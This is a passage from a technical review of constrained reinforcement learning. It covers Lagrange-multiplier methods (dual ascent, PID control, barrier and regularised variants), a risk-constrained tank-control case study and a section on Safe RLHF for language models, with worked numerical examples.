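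Li and colleagues had a reason to do without this advantage. A schedule known in advance removes the uncertainty from the column's feed, so they could then plan the column's heating and reflux with ordinary deterministic methods. They also carried out the plans on a real pilot column. A feedback controller reduces the average deviation but passes part of the random inflow on to the column, and the squared deviation does not measure the problems this causes for the operators.

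A fairer comparison would have used a version of the engineers' method with feedback, such as the one Li and colleagues describe in their later paper on chance constraints. After each time step, the computer uses the new level to re-optimise the remaining schedule, then carries out only the next step. Geibel and Wysotzki mention this possibility but consider it beyond their scope.

Reinforcement learning was not the only way to plan with feedback when the inflow distribution was known. Steinbach (2004), in *Robust Process Control by Dynamic Stochastic Programming*, treated a similar buffer tank by listing possible inflow histories as a branching tree and choosing an outflow for each branch. Eight periods with five branches at each split gave 78,125 scenarios, and an ordinary PC of the time could solve the problem in about 2 to 13 seconds. His level limits had to hold in every scenario, whereas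 those in the 2005 task had to hold with a given probability, so his results do not provide the missing comparison.

The learned schedule's small lead at 80% safety is harder to explain, because neither it nor the schedule it beat uses feedback. Li shows that for a linear tank with Gaussian inflows, the schedules that satisfy the chance constraint form a convex set. A standard solver should therefore come close to the best of them, and a learned schedule should at most match the solver's. The solver estimates probabilities and gradients by sampling, so it may have stopped slightly short of the optimum.

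The learned schedule may also have been a little riskier than 20%. Between 80% and 90% safety, each extra percentage point of safety adds an average of 0.0036 to the deviation of Li and colleagues' schedule, so an excess risk of a point or two could account for a lead of 0.0019. Geibel and Wysotzki do not give the measured risks next to the deviations, so the table does not show whether this happened. The feedback controller's lead at 90% is 0.0284, which is much too large to explain this way.

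They also compared how safe each approach could make the tank if smoothness did not matter. The feedback controller stayed within the limits with probability 1.0, the learned schedule with probability 0.99, and Li and colleagues' method with probability 0.999. The difference between 1.0 and 0.999 means little, because a controller that fails on average once in 1,000 runs has a 37% chance of passing a test of 1,000 runs without a failure.

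### Choosing the weight from noisy results

For the feedback controller, the estimated risk and value both rose with ξ overall, as the theory of the weighted criterion predicts. In example runs at risk limits of 1%, 5% and 10%, the outflow moved closer to 0.8 as the limit rose. At large ξ, the agent came close to choosing 0.8 at every step. The learned schedule had a higher minimum risk, 2.1%, and its risk grew much faster as ξ increased.

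The curves were not smooth, however, because learning with a larger weight can produce a worse policy. Geibel and Wysotzki therefore chose the weight with the highest estimated value among those whose estimated risk was below the limit. This worked better than choosing the largest of those weights.

A small example shows why:

| ξ | Estimated value | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.030 | 7% |
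| 4 | −0.021 | 9% |
| 5 | −0.026 | 8% |
| 6 | −0.018 | 12% |

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the limit is 10% and the largest feasible weight is 5, but the policy learned at 4 is also feasible and has a smaller deviation. An agent that stopped at the first violation and returned the last feasible policy would miss the better one it had already learned. If the agent has kept its earlier policies, it can choose the feasible one with the smallest deviation without extra training. Noise can also cause a violation too early, and the agent then has to try higher weights to find the remaining feasible policies.

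This rule, however, favours policies whose risk the agent has underestimated. Suppose 20 policies all have a true risk of 10.5%, and the designer measures each on 1,000 separate runs. About 30% of such measurements come out at 10% or less, so at least one of the 20 policies will almost certainly appear to meet a 10% limit. The designer can guard against this by retesting the chosen policy on fresh runs and rejecting it if it fails.

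### A risk parameter that had no effect

The tank experiment also tested the claim that variability of the return is the wrong notion of risk for such problems. In 1999, Neuneier and Mihatsch had published a risk-sensitive form of Q-learning that can react more strongly to disappointing outcomes than to pleasant ones. A parameter κ between −1 and 1 controls the difference. Values near 1 make the agent concentrate on bad outcomes, 0 gives ordinary Q-learning, and values near −1 make it seek risk.

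Geibel and Wysotzki ran this algorithm on the tank at several values of κ, and it learned the same policy each time, which was to always let out 0.8. This policy has a squared deviation of zero on every run. Its best, worst and average returns are all 0, the highest possible, so even the most cautious setting of κ does not favor a different policy. However, this policy would often leave the tank too full or too empty.

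The result follows from the reward, which does not depend on the level. If the reward had included a penalty for each violation, the return of the constant policy would have varied from run to run, and κ could have had an effect. The test therefore does not show how Neuneier and Mihatsch's algorithm would compare under such a reward.

### Two-peaked inflows

In the last experiment, the controller had to keep both the level and the composition of the liquid within limits. The share of one substance in the tank had to stay between 0.1 and 0.4, and the share of the other between 0.6 and 0.9. The controller could influence the composition only indirectly, through the outflow. The equations are nonlinear because a given inflow changes the mixture twice as much when the tank is half as full, so the level determines how strongly the tank evens out the incoming concentrations.

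Geibel and Wysotzki also tested a non-Gaussian distribution for the concentrations of the incoming liquid. At the start of each run, they shifted the average concentration profile up or down by 0.04 with equal probability, which gave a distribution with two peaks. This modeled the possibility that the upstream plants were all producing more than usual, or all less, depending on the hour or the day of the week. The method that Li and colleagues had used for the tank level does not cover this case. In their paper on chance constraints, Li and colleagues still described joint constraints on nonlinear processes as difficult.

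The agent observed the time, the level and the two concentrations. Value and risk again rose with ξ, and the search produced policies with a fairly wide range of values and risks. The lowest risk it reached was 6.2%, so the search would have found no policy for a user who required 95% safety. Geibel and Wysotzki suspected that the agent lacked information and that observing the inflows or some past values would lower the risk, but they did not test this. Without another method for comparison, it is unclear how much of the 6.2% was unavoidable and how much came from imperfect learning.

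### Missing comparisons

Geibel and Wysotzki did not compare their method on either task with ordinary Q-learning using a fixed penalty for errors, the alternative they argue against at the start of their paper. In the tank task, the discount factors are equal, so a penalty of 1/ξ has the same optimal policies as the weighted criterion. A designer who tried a series of penalties and measured the risk of each resulting controller might have found equally good ones. The certain advantage of the separate risk estimate was that it provided a continually updated figure to compare with the limit during the search.

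All the learning took place in simulation, where an overflow does no damage, and Geibel and Wysotzki do not report how many violations occurred during training. On a real tank, this number could matter more than the final risk. The comparison with the engineers' schedule also used generous risk limits, 10% and 20%. If the limit were one failure in 10,000 runs, a controller exactly at that limit would complete a test of 1,000 runs without a failure about 90% of the time. Many controllers with several times the allowed risk would also pass, though less often.

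## Adjusting the multiplier during training

In the tank experiments, Geibel and Wysotzki trained a controller for each weight and then measured its risk. Most later methods adjust the multiplier λ during training, so they need only one run instead of one for each weight.

### Dual ascent

After each round of training, the agent measures the risk ρ of its current policy, compares it with the limit ω and updates the multiplier:

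λ ← max(0, λ + η(ρ − ω))

The step size η sets how much λ changes for a given gap between the policy's risk and the limit. When the risk exceeds the limit, λ rises and risk is penalized more heavily in the next round, and when the risk is below the limit, λ falls. The maximum with 0 keeps λ from becoming negative, which would reward the agent for taking risks.

In the earlier example of the delivery robot with three speeds and a risk limit of 7%, the robot drives fast at any λ below about 66.7 and slowly at any λ above that. If λ = 60 and η = 100, the robot drives fast, so its risk is 10% and the new multiplier is 60 + 100 × (0.10 − 0.07) = 63.

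This rule is gradient descent on the upper bound d(λ), whose minimum gives the best multiplier. The slope of the bound is ω − ρ for the policy that is best at that λ. At λ = 60 the bound is 10 − 0.03λ, which falls as λ rises. The name "dual ascent" comes from textbooks that state the problem as minimising an objective instead of maximising a return, which reverses the signs.

If the robot starts at λ = 0, it drives fast for 23 rounds while λ climbs by 3 each time. Then it begins to switch:

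| Round | λ | Speed | Risk | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 66 | Fast | 10% | 69 |
| 24 | 69 | Slow | 1% | 63 |
| 25 | 63 | Fast | 10% | 66 |
| 26 | 66 | Fast | 10% | 69 |
| 27 | 69 | Slow | 1% | 63 |

The pattern repeats forever, with two fast rounds for every slow one, so the robot's average risk is 7%, as in the optimal mix. But whenever the designer stops training, the robot has a policy that either breaks the limit or is worth only 4.

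A smaller step of η = 10 keeps λ between 66.3 and 66.9, but the robot switches speeds just as often. It also takes 223 rounds instead of 23 to slow down for the first time.

Those early rounds are the main practical difference from the 2005 sweep. The sweep begins at the safe end, and in this example only the last of its nine rounds produces a policy above the limit. Dual ascent usually begins at λ = 0, where the agent ignores risk, and the agent exceeds the limit until λ is high enough. A designer could start λ at 200, but the robot would drive slowly for 23 rounds before the same switching began. The sweep also ends with a policy whose risk the agent has measured, which dual ascent does not guarantee.

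The multiplier also tracks the agent's total excess over the limit. If λ starts at 0 and the maximum never takes effect, λ after N rounds is η times the sum of all the excesses, so the average excess is λ/(ηN). As long as λ stays bounded, this average shrinks towards zero as N grows, whatever the risks of the individual policies. After 100 rounds the robot's λ is 66, and its average risk has been 7 + 0.66 = 7.66%. After 1,000 rounds the average has fallen to 7.07%.

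### Why the policy has to learn faster than the multiplier

The robot in the table finds its best speed immediately in every round. A real agent needs time to respond to a new λ, and until it does, its measured risk reflects an earlier value. If the robot always changes speed five rounds late, it keeps driving fast until λ reaches 84, then drives slowly until λ falls to 36, repeating a cycle of 16 fast rounds and 8 slow ones. The average risk is still 7%, but the risk now exceeds the limit for 16 rounds at a time.

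The usual remedy is to change λ so slowly that the policy almost finishes adapting before λ moves appreciably. Borkar proved in 2005 that gradient updates of λ converge to the best multiplier when λ changes this slowly in an actor-critic method, where an actor learns the policy and a critic learns its value. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, summarise his condition as requiring both the policy and the value estimates to change on a faster timescale than λ.

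Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, state the condition in terms of step sizes. Let η₁(k) be the step size for λ at update k and η₂(k) the step size for the policy. They require that

Σ η₁(k) = Σ η₂(k) = ∞, Σ (η₁(k)² + η₂(k)²) < ∞, η₁(k)/η₂(k) → 0

The infinite sums of the step sizes allow λ and the policy to move as far as they need to, and the finite sums of squares make the measurement noise average out. The condition on the ratio makes λ change more and more slowly relative to the policy, so λ is nearly constant while the policy adapts. For example, η₁ = 1/k and η₂ = 1/k^0.6 satisfy all three conditions. After 1,000 updates, the step for λ is about 6% of the step for the policy, and after a million it is 0.4%.

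Under these conditions and some standard technical ones, Tessler and colleagues prove that the policy and multiplier converge to a fixed point. If every local minimum of the cost meets the limit, so does the fixed point. They do not prove that the resulting policy is the best feasible one, and they note that doing so would require stronger assumptions, such as convexity, which seldom hold in practice.

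With only three fixed speeds to choose from, the robot's training has no fixed point. λ can stop changing at a positive value only if the risk equals the limit of 7%, and no speed has exactly that risk. With shrinking steps, λ still converges to 66.7, but the speed keeps switching. A policy with adjustable probabilities could settle, with the robot driving fast on two thirds of its runs, if the learning rule finds this mix.

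Tessler and colleagues' agent learns its policy from the reward r − λc, where c is the cost of a step, and discounts both parts. It adjusts λ using the original constraint, measured over complete runs. Geibel and Wysotzki had similarly proposed learning with the discounted risk and using the true risk to decide when to stop. This approach works only if minimising the discounted cost leads to policies that meet the original limit. If discounting gives a likely late error a lower discounted cost than a less likely early one, raising λ cannot correct the agent's choice.

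One of their experiments resembles Geibel and Wysotzki's problem. A rover crosses a grid to a goal, the shorter routes pass more rocks, and a crash ends the run. They tried limits of 1% and 50% on the probability of a crash. Their method learned faster and varied less between runs than one that estimated the whole Lagrangian from complete runs.

They also compared the adjusted λ with four fixed values on six simulated robots that had to keep their average motor torque below 25%:

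| Robot | λ = 0.1: torque | λ = 0.1: reward | Adjusted λ: torque | Adjusted λ: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 13.9% | −0.4 | 26.7% | 1,547 |
| Walker2d | 13.6% | 824 | 25.2% | 592 |
| Humanoid | 28.5% | 1,152 | 24.3% | 606 |

The fixed value of 0.1 left HalfCheetah unable to move, worked better than the adjusted λ on Walker2d, and was too low for Humanoid. These results support their claim that a coefficient tuned on one task may fail on another. They are weaker evidence that adjusting λ beats careful tuning, because the other fixed values were 0, 0.00001 and 100, with very large gaps between them. The adjusted λ also ended slightly above the limit on three of the six robots.

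### Averages, inputs and a policy that settles

The simplest response to the switching is to keep the policies from many rounds and draw one at random at the start of each run. For the robot, a draw from rounds 24 to 26 gives the optimal mix. A draw from the first 100 rounds gives a risk of 7.66% because it includes the early fast rounds, which the designer should discard. With neural networks, this method requires storing many copies of the policy. Users who object to randomised behaviour will also object to this method.

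Calvo-Fullana and colleagues train an agent that keeps adjusting λ after training. To avoid storing a separate policy for each λ, they make λ an input to a single network. During training, the agent draws a state and a value of λ at random and learns to maximise the weighted reward for that λ. When the agent is in use, λ starts at 0 and the network's weights stay fixed.

They prove that if some policy can meet the constraints by some margin, the resulting behaviour meets them in the long run with probability 1. Its average reward is within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where B is the largest possible difference between a measured reward and its requirement.

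A small η tightens this bound but slows the adjustment of λ. Suppose the robot updates λ after every run, counting a fall as 1 and no fall as 0. The largest excess is then 1 − 0.07 = 0.93. At η = 100 the bound is 43 points, which is useless because the robot earns at most 10. At η = 0.1 the bound is only 0.04 points, but λ needs about 22,000 runs to climb from 0 to 66.7, and the robot drives fast on all of them. Starting λ near a value found during training would avoid most of these runs.

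Other methods change the problem so that the last policy converges. Spoor and colleagues cite work by Ding and others on a regularised Lagrangian, which aims for more than asymptotic guarantees of safety. A regulariser is an extra term that smooths the objective. The robot example shows why this can work. Suppose the robot receives a small bonus for choosing at random, so that the odds of driving fast rather than slowly are e^(D/0.1), where D is the difference between the two weighted scores. The odds are 2 to 1 when D = 0.069, which happens at λ ≈ 65.9. The risk is then exactly 7%, and with η = 10 the multiplier settles there, because a small rise in λ now makes the robot drive fast slightly less often instead of never. This method produces a single final policy, but that policy is still randomised, so it does not help a user who wants the robot to behave predictably.

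### PID control of the multiplier

Even when a resting point exists, λ may overshoot it repeatedly because it reacts late. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, traced this to the dual ascent update, which adds up past excesses and is therefore a form of what engineers call integral control. As long as the cost is above the limit, λ keeps rising, even if the cost is already falling. λ therefore peaks just as the cost reaches the limit, and the high penalty makes the agent more cautious than necessary. Stooke and colleagues observed this pattern in their training runs, where λ lagged a quarter of a cycle behind the cost.

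They replaced the update with a PID controller, a standard device for keeping a machine at a set temperature or speed. After each round, with cost C and limit d, it computes

- Δ = C − d
- I ← max(0, I + Δ)
- ∂ = max(0, C − C_previous)
- λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)

The integral term K_I I is the old dual update, so the method reduces to dual ascent when K_P = K_D = 0. The proportional term K_P Δ responds to the current excess cost and disappears as soon as the cost returns to the limit. The derivative term K_D ∂ responds to a rise in cost, even while the cost is still below the limit. It does not respond to falls in cost, so it never discourages the agent from becoming safer.

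The following example uses a risk limit of 7%, an integral that starts at 0.60, and gains of K_P = 200, K_I = 100 and K_D = 100. The risk values are invented, and the value before the first one is 7%.

| Risk | Integral term | Proportional term | Derivative term | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 62 | 4 | 2 | 68 |
| 11% | 66 | 8 | 2 | 76 |
| 9% | 68 | 4 | 0 | 72 |
| 7% | 68 | 0 | 0 | 68 |
| 5% | 66 | −4 | 0 | 62 |

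With the integral term alone, λ would still be at its peak of 68 in the fourth round, when the risk is back at the limit. With all three terms, λ peaks with the risk in the second round and falls in the third. The integral term is still necessary because the other two are 0 when the risk stays at the limit, so without it the agent would receive no penalty for risk.

Stooke and colleagues support this with an older analysis by Platt and Barr (1988). For a constraint that must hold with equality, and for very small steps, the policy's parameters x follow

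ẍ + Aẋ + αg∇g = 0

where g is the excess, ∇g its gradient, α the step size for λ, and A a matrix that depends on the curvature of the objective and the constraint. This is the equation of a weight on a spring, with A as the friction. If the friction is low, the weight swings back and forth for a long time. A proportional term of strength β changes A to A + β∇g∇gᵀ, and the added part can only increase the friction.

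Tests of the method used simulated robots that move towards goals among hazards. Proportional control removed most of the oscillation over a wide range of K_I. A large K_I on its own also removed it, but in one task with a four-legged robot, λ then jumped between very low and very high values from round to round, and the return fell because the agent spent many rounds learning only to reduce cost. Derivative control removed the remaining overshoot.

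Dividing the objective by 1 + λ made training more stable, since a multiplier of 66.7 would otherwise make each learning step dozens of times larger. Learning return and cost separately, as Geibel and Wysotzki had done with their two tables, also improved stability, because a new λ takes effect without relearning a combined value.

PID control damps swings caused by delay, but it cannot stop the robot with three speeds from switching, because the integral term changes in every round in which the risk differs from 7%. Later comparisons are also less favourable to PID than the original one. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID and ordinary dual updates even after considerable tuning, and Spoor and colleagues found neither consistently better.

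### Corrections that depend on the distance to the limit

Two methods from 2026 are meant to reduce the delay by adding a penalty that depends on the policy's current position. *CSPO* (constraint-sensitive policy optimization; Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) is based on the observation that the same excess can be easy or hard to remove. A strong correction will overshoot if a small change in the policy's parameters lowers the cost a lot, and a weak correction will take too long if such a change hardly affects the cost.

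To first order, the shortest way back to the limit has length g/‖∇g‖, the excess divided by the steepness of the cost. Belouadah and colleagues want each update to cover a fraction α of this distance, so they use the effective multiplier

λ + α·max(0, g)/(‖∇g‖² + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose the excess is 5 and α = 0.3. If the steepness is 10, the limit is 0.5 units away, and the extra multiplier is 0.3 × 5/100 = 0.015. Multiplied by the gradient of 10, it moves the parameters by 0.15, which is 30% of the distance. If the steepness is 1, the limit is 5 units away, the extra multiplier is 1.5, and the parameters move by 1.5, again 30%. (This assumes a learning rate of 1 and ignores the pull of the reward and of λ itself.)

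The extra term is zero once the policy is within the limit, so the method has the same candidate solutions as the original problem. Belouadah and colleagues prove that the method gets within any chosen tolerance of such a candidate, under assumptions that include smooth objectives and the existence of a policy that meets the limit with some margin. Their bound on the number of updates grows with the sixth power of the inverse of the tolerance, so halving the tolerance multiplies the bound by 64.

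In their experiments on nine simulated tasks, the method usually had the highest return among those that met the cost limit. On HalfCheetah, however, its return was 2,008, while a competitor that also met the limit reached 2,871. After a violation, the simulated humanoid took an average of 2.3 rounds to get back within the limit where the cost was flat and 6.2 where it was steep, so the method does recover more slowly and cautiously in steep regions. They acknowledge that it needs accurate gradients of the cost, which are hard to obtain when costs are sparse. Geibel and Wysotzki's risk signal is extremely sparse, since it is 1 at most once per run.

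Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, object that a Lagrangian method reacts only after a violation. They add a barrier, a penalty that grows as the policy approaches the limit from the safe side. The barrier acts like a multiplier of 1/(τs), capped at τ, where s is the remaining slack and τ is a constant the designer chooses. With τ = 10, a slack of 0.5 gives a multiplier of 0.2, a slack of 0.1 gives 1, and any slack below 0.01 gives 10.

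The maximum keeps training stable, but the designer must set it high enough. The robot with three speeds stops driving fast only if the penalty for risk is considerably more than 10 points per unit of probability, so with τ = 10 it would exceed its limit. With τ = 200, the barrier reduces the score of the fast speed from 10 to about 3.9, that of the medium speed from 6 to 5.98, and that of the slow speed from 4 to 3.99, so the robot chooses the medium speed. No fixed weight can produce this choice. The barrier can because its penalty is a curved function of the risk, unlike the linear penalty λρ.

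Q-learning's one-step update cannot use such a penalty directly, because a curved function of the total risk is not a sum of rewards along the run. Yang and colleagues instead adjust the parameters of a policy by gradient steps. These steps find nearby improvements, so they may never reach the medium speed from a distant starting point.

### Multipliers that depend on the state

If a single λ is used for many starting squares, a value high enough for a square beside the ledge may make the robot needlessly cautious when it starts in the middle of the platform. Dual ascent extends easily to a separate multiplier λ(x) for each starting square, which the agent updates using that square's excess risk, ρ(x) − ω. Geibel and Wysotzki also proposed state-dependent weights. With continuous states, there are too many multipliers for a table, so a neural network would have to predict them.

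In a related method, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2024) train a network to set the size of the penalty according to how severely the policy violates its constraints, so the designer does not have to choose a fixed coefficient (*Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints*).

If the multiplier λ depends on where a run started and stays the same until the run ends, each run has an ordinary weighted criterion. If λ depends on the present state, the robot's plans can reverse, a difficulty that a single λ avoids. On the square beside the ledge, where the robot's preference changed at ξ ≈ 0.047, the robot turns inward if λ is above about 21.4. If λ is 30 on the previous square and 15 on this one, then, ignoring the discount, the robot plans on the previous square to turn inward at the next, but goes along the edge when it gets there. The unequal discount factors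 caused the same kind of reversal, and learning may again fail to converge.

### Safe RLHF

Developers of language models face a similar trade-off, because a model that refuses every request is harmless but useless. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce responses with a high predicted reward. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) split this reward into separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, and balanced them with a multiplier adjusted during training.

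Their crowdworkers ranked each pair of responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They also marked a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. Dai and colleagues trained a reward model R on the first ranking and a cost model C on the second ranking and the safety labels. The cost is positive for responses the model considers harmful and negative for the rest. Ideally every response would have a cost of at most 0, but because this is hard to guarantee, they limit the average instead:

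maximise E[R] subject to E[C] + d ≤ 0

A larger d makes the limit stricter. The training alternates between updates of the language model and of λ. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also process images, gives the update as

ln λ ← ln λ + α·λ·J

where J is a moving average of the excess cost. This is dual ascent on the logarithm of λ, so λ can approach 0 but never become negative. With α = 0.1 and J = 2, a multiplier of 1 rises to 1.22, while a multiplier of 5 jumps to 13.6, so the rule reacts much more violently when λ is already high.

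Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of the method to Alpaca-7B, a small language model. On their test prompts, the share of responses that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also rated the final model as more helpful than the original. These improvements cannot be attributed to the multiplier alone, because each round also included new human comparisons, and from the second round on, researchers searched for prompts that provoked harmful responses and added them to the training data.

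The comparison with fixed weights better isolates the effect of adjusting the multiplier. They trained with the combined reward R − νC for ν = 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100, and had GPT-4 compare the results with the original model. The two lowest and three highest weights improved one goal but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but the plot of win rates still shows them behind the adjusted multiplier.

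This result is hard to interpret. In theory, every solution of the constrained problem also maximises the weighted sum at the best fixed multiplier, so a changing λ should not reach a better trade-off than every fixed one. The advantage may arise during training, because lowering λ once the model is safe lets training focus on helpfulness. It may also reflect the gaps between the seven fixed weights or the preferences of a single automated judge.

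The constraint also limits a different quantity from the one Geibel and Wysotzki limit. Their risk signal is 0 or 1, so its average total is a probability. The cost C is an open-ended score, and harmless responses with very low scores can offset harmful ones. Suppose 40% of a model's responses are harmful with a score of 3, and the rest have a score of −5. The average is −1.8, so the model meets the limit when d = 0. If another model has 20% harmful responses with a score of 6, and the rest have a score of −1, its average is 0.4. It breaks the limit despite having half as many harmful responses. Some of this may be desirable if higher scores mean worse harm, but nobody chose how the scores should trade off against each other, and the average doesn't show how often responses are harmful.

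The safety labels train the cost model so that 1/(1 + e^(−C)) estimates the probability that a response with score C is harmful. For the first of the two models, this estimate averages about 39%, close to the true rate of 40%. But the cost model's accuracy limits how low a rate it can measure. The combined cost model that Dai and colleagues used for evaluation classified about 86% of responses correctly. If it were equally accurate on harmful and harmless responses, it would flag about 16% of responses as harmful for a model whose true rate was 2.45%.

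Several successors change the constraint or drop the adjusted multiplier. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) reviews some of them and introduces LARA, which leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates its response. HC-RLHF (2025) replaces the limit on the average cost with a guarantee that holds with high confidence. RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs, so that many very harmless responses offset a few harmful ones less easily. SafeDPO (2025) turns the constrained problem into supervised learning on the comparisons, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty in place of an updated λ. The methods that rely on a learned cost inherit its errors, so even a high-confidence guarantee about that cost limits actual harm only to the extent that the two agree.

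## Why the multiplier is hard to tune

A designer who fixes λ in advance must guess how much return the agent should give up for a given reduction in risk. Dual ascent instead requires the designer to choose a step size, a starting value and often a ceiling for λ. Good choices depend on features of the task, such as the units of the reward, that are unrelated to how much risk is acceptable.

### Units

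The robot with three speeds switches from fast to slow at λ ≈ 66.7, because driving slowly lowers its return by 6 points and its risk by 9 percentage points. If the designer counts deliveries in cents instead of dollars, every return is 100 times as large, driving slowly lowers the return by 600 points, and the robot switches at λ ≈ 6,667. With λ = 80, the robot drives slowly when returns are in dollars but always drives fast when they are in cents.

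Dual ascent does not remove this problem. With the step size of 100 from the earlier example, λ passes 66.7 after 23 rounds but takes 2,223 rounds to pass 6,667. Stooke and colleagues point out that the starting value of λ and all the gains of a PID controller must grow by the same factor as the rewards. The balance between reward and cost can also shift while a single agent learns, so settings that work early in training may not work later.

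The discount factor also affects the scale of the return. A robot that earns 1 point per step forever has a return of 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. If the risk stays undiscounted, a designer who switches between these values to speed up learning may have to change λ by a factor of ten.

Stooke and colleagues proposed a remedy for agents that learn by gradient steps. Let g_R be the gradient of the return, the direction in which a small change of the policy raises the return fastest, and g_C the gradient of the cost. The agent moves its policy in the direction

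(1 − u) g_R − u β g_C, with u = λ/(1 + λ) and β = ‖g_R‖/‖g_C‖

The factor β rescales the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient, so at λ = 1 both have equal influence. If the rewards grow by a factor of 100, β does too, and the balance stays the same. A test in a simulated navigation task with a cost limit of 25 multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10. The three learning curves were nearly identical with β but very different without it.

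Rescaling puts reward and cost in the same units, but a fixed λ still does not make training stop at the cost limit. If λ is below 1, the reward part of the gradient is always longer than the cost part, so with exact gradients every small step raises the return, no matter how high the cost is. If λ is above 1, every small step lowers the cost, even when it is already below the limit. Training with a fixed λ therefore produces intermediate policies only through noise, finite steps and limited training time. Dual ascent still works with rescaling because it moves λ above or below 1 according to the measured cost.

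### Errors that end the episode

Suppose the robot loses 1 point for each step, 50 steps remain, and a fall ends the run. Before the risk penalty is counted, the robot loses about 50 more points by driving on than by driving over the edge at once, so it will drive on only if λ exceeds 50. If a designer chose λ = 40 because it seemed a severe penalty, the robot would head for the edge. With 5 steps left, a λ of 6 is enough, so a single λ for the whole route has to be set for the squares farthest from the end.

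The required λ grows further if the robot cannot fully avoid the fall. If driving on still leads to a fall near the end of the route in 20% of runs, it removes only 80 percentage points of risk, and λ must exceed 50/0.8 = 62.5. If it leads to a fall in 90% of runs, λ must exceed 50/0.1 = 500.

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, turn this into a formula. They look for the smallest penalty that makes the policy of least risk optimal, whatever the other rewards are. For step rewards between r_min and r_max, the penalty is

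(r_max − r_min) · D/C

(or −r_min, if that is larger). The "diameter" D is the longest average time to end the run among policies that eventually end it. The "controllability" C measures how much the choice of policy changes the probability of a safe ending. It is 1 in their deterministic example and falls towards 0 as the outcome depends more on chance. With D = 50, step rewards between −1 and 0, and C = 0.1, the formula gives 500, as in the calculation above.

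They also claim that any smaller penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe for all rewards, which is too strong. If a delivery earns 1 point, each step subtracts 0.01 and the robot never slips, it avoids the edge without any penalty, because a fall would prevent the delivery. The formula is better read as giving a penalty that is large enough in the worst case, which can be far larger than a particular task needs.

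Researchers tested Q-learning on a small grid with one lava square, varying the reward for entering the lava from −5 to 0. The agent gained 1 for reaching the goal, lost 0.1 per step and moved at random a quarter of the time. With small penalties, it learned policies that ended runs early in the lava, while large penalties slowed learning. A version that estimated the penalty from its own value estimates during training balanced safety and learning speed well, and it learned larger penalties when the agent moved at random more often.

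With this penalty, the designer does not have to choose λ, but the problem is different from Geibel and Wysotzki's. The penalty is meant to minimize risk, so the robot with two routes would take the middle one even if the user accepted a risk of 20%.

Ending the episode at an error did little harm in the two experiments of 2005. In the grid world, an agent that makes an error loses the goal reward, so the right λ is lower than it would otherwise be. In the tank task, termination raises the right λ, because every reward is zero or negative and Geibel and Wysotzki set the value of an error state to zero. A violation therefore spares the controller the penalties for all later deviations from the ideal outflow. Those penalties were small, since the feedback controller's whole deviation at 90% safety was only 0.02.

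A long delay between a mistake and the error it causes also raises the necessary penalty if the agent discounts the future. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) considers an agent that stays in an unsafe state forever and loses C points at every step there. A mistake leads to such a state within H steps, and until then the agent may collect the highest reward. For the mistake to look worse than the worst safe behaviour, C must exceed

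(r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, this is 0.11 for H = 10 and 1.73 for H = 100. So the designer needs a penalty 16 times as large when the tank overflows 100 steps after the wrong decision as when it overflows after 10.

### Rare errors

A designer can correct a bad λ only after measuring the risk it produces. Since each run either ends in an error or does not, the measured share of errors in n runs has a standard error of √(ρ(1 − ρ)/n). For 1,000 runs this gives:

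| True risk | Expected errors | Standard error | Relative to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 0.95 percentage points | 9% |
| 1% | 10 | 0.31 percentage points | 31% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.10 percentage points | 100% |

At a true risk of 1%, a measurement of 0.7% or 1.3% is therefore ordinary. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 percentage points takes about 9,900 runs, so a sweep over 20 weights would need almost 200,000 runs for measurement alone. To claim with 95% confidence that the risk is below 0.1%, the designer needs about 3,000 runs with no errors, or about 4,700 if one error occurs.

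During dual ascent the agent usually measures the risk on far fewer runs. Suppose the limit and the policy's true risk are both 1%, and each update uses 100 runs with a step size of 100. About 37% of updates see no errors, and λ falls by 1. Another 37% see one error, and λ stays the same. The remaining 26% see two or more, and λ rises by at least 1. So λ changes in nearly two thirds of the updates even though the policy's risk is exactly at the limit. A smaller step size reduces these changes, but it also makes λ slower to respond when the risk really changes.

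Gradient rescaling can make this worse. In a batch without errors, the cost gradient is either zero, which leaves β undefined, or only estimation noise. In the second case, dividing the gradient by its length gives the noise as much influence as the reward.

*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why computing the best λ directly for the current policy fails. For a fixed policy with cost c and limit d, the quantity to minimise is λ(d − c), a straight line in λ. The best λ therefore jumps from 0 to the largest allowed value as c rises past d, even when the agent knows the cost exactly. With a limit of 1%, measurements of 0.9% and 1.1% would give opposite extremes, and the table above shows that chance alone easily produces both.

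The paper's remedy includes a quadratic term that makes the response continuous. In the simplest version, which adds (κ/2)λ² to the line, the minimum is at λ = (c − d)/κ, so λ is 0 when the risk equals the limit. The robot with three speeds needs λ ≈ 66.7. With κ = 0.0001, its risk would have to stay 0.67 percentage points above the limit to keep λ that high. A smaller κ reduces this excess but makes λ more sensitive to noise again.

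### Errors in the risk estimate

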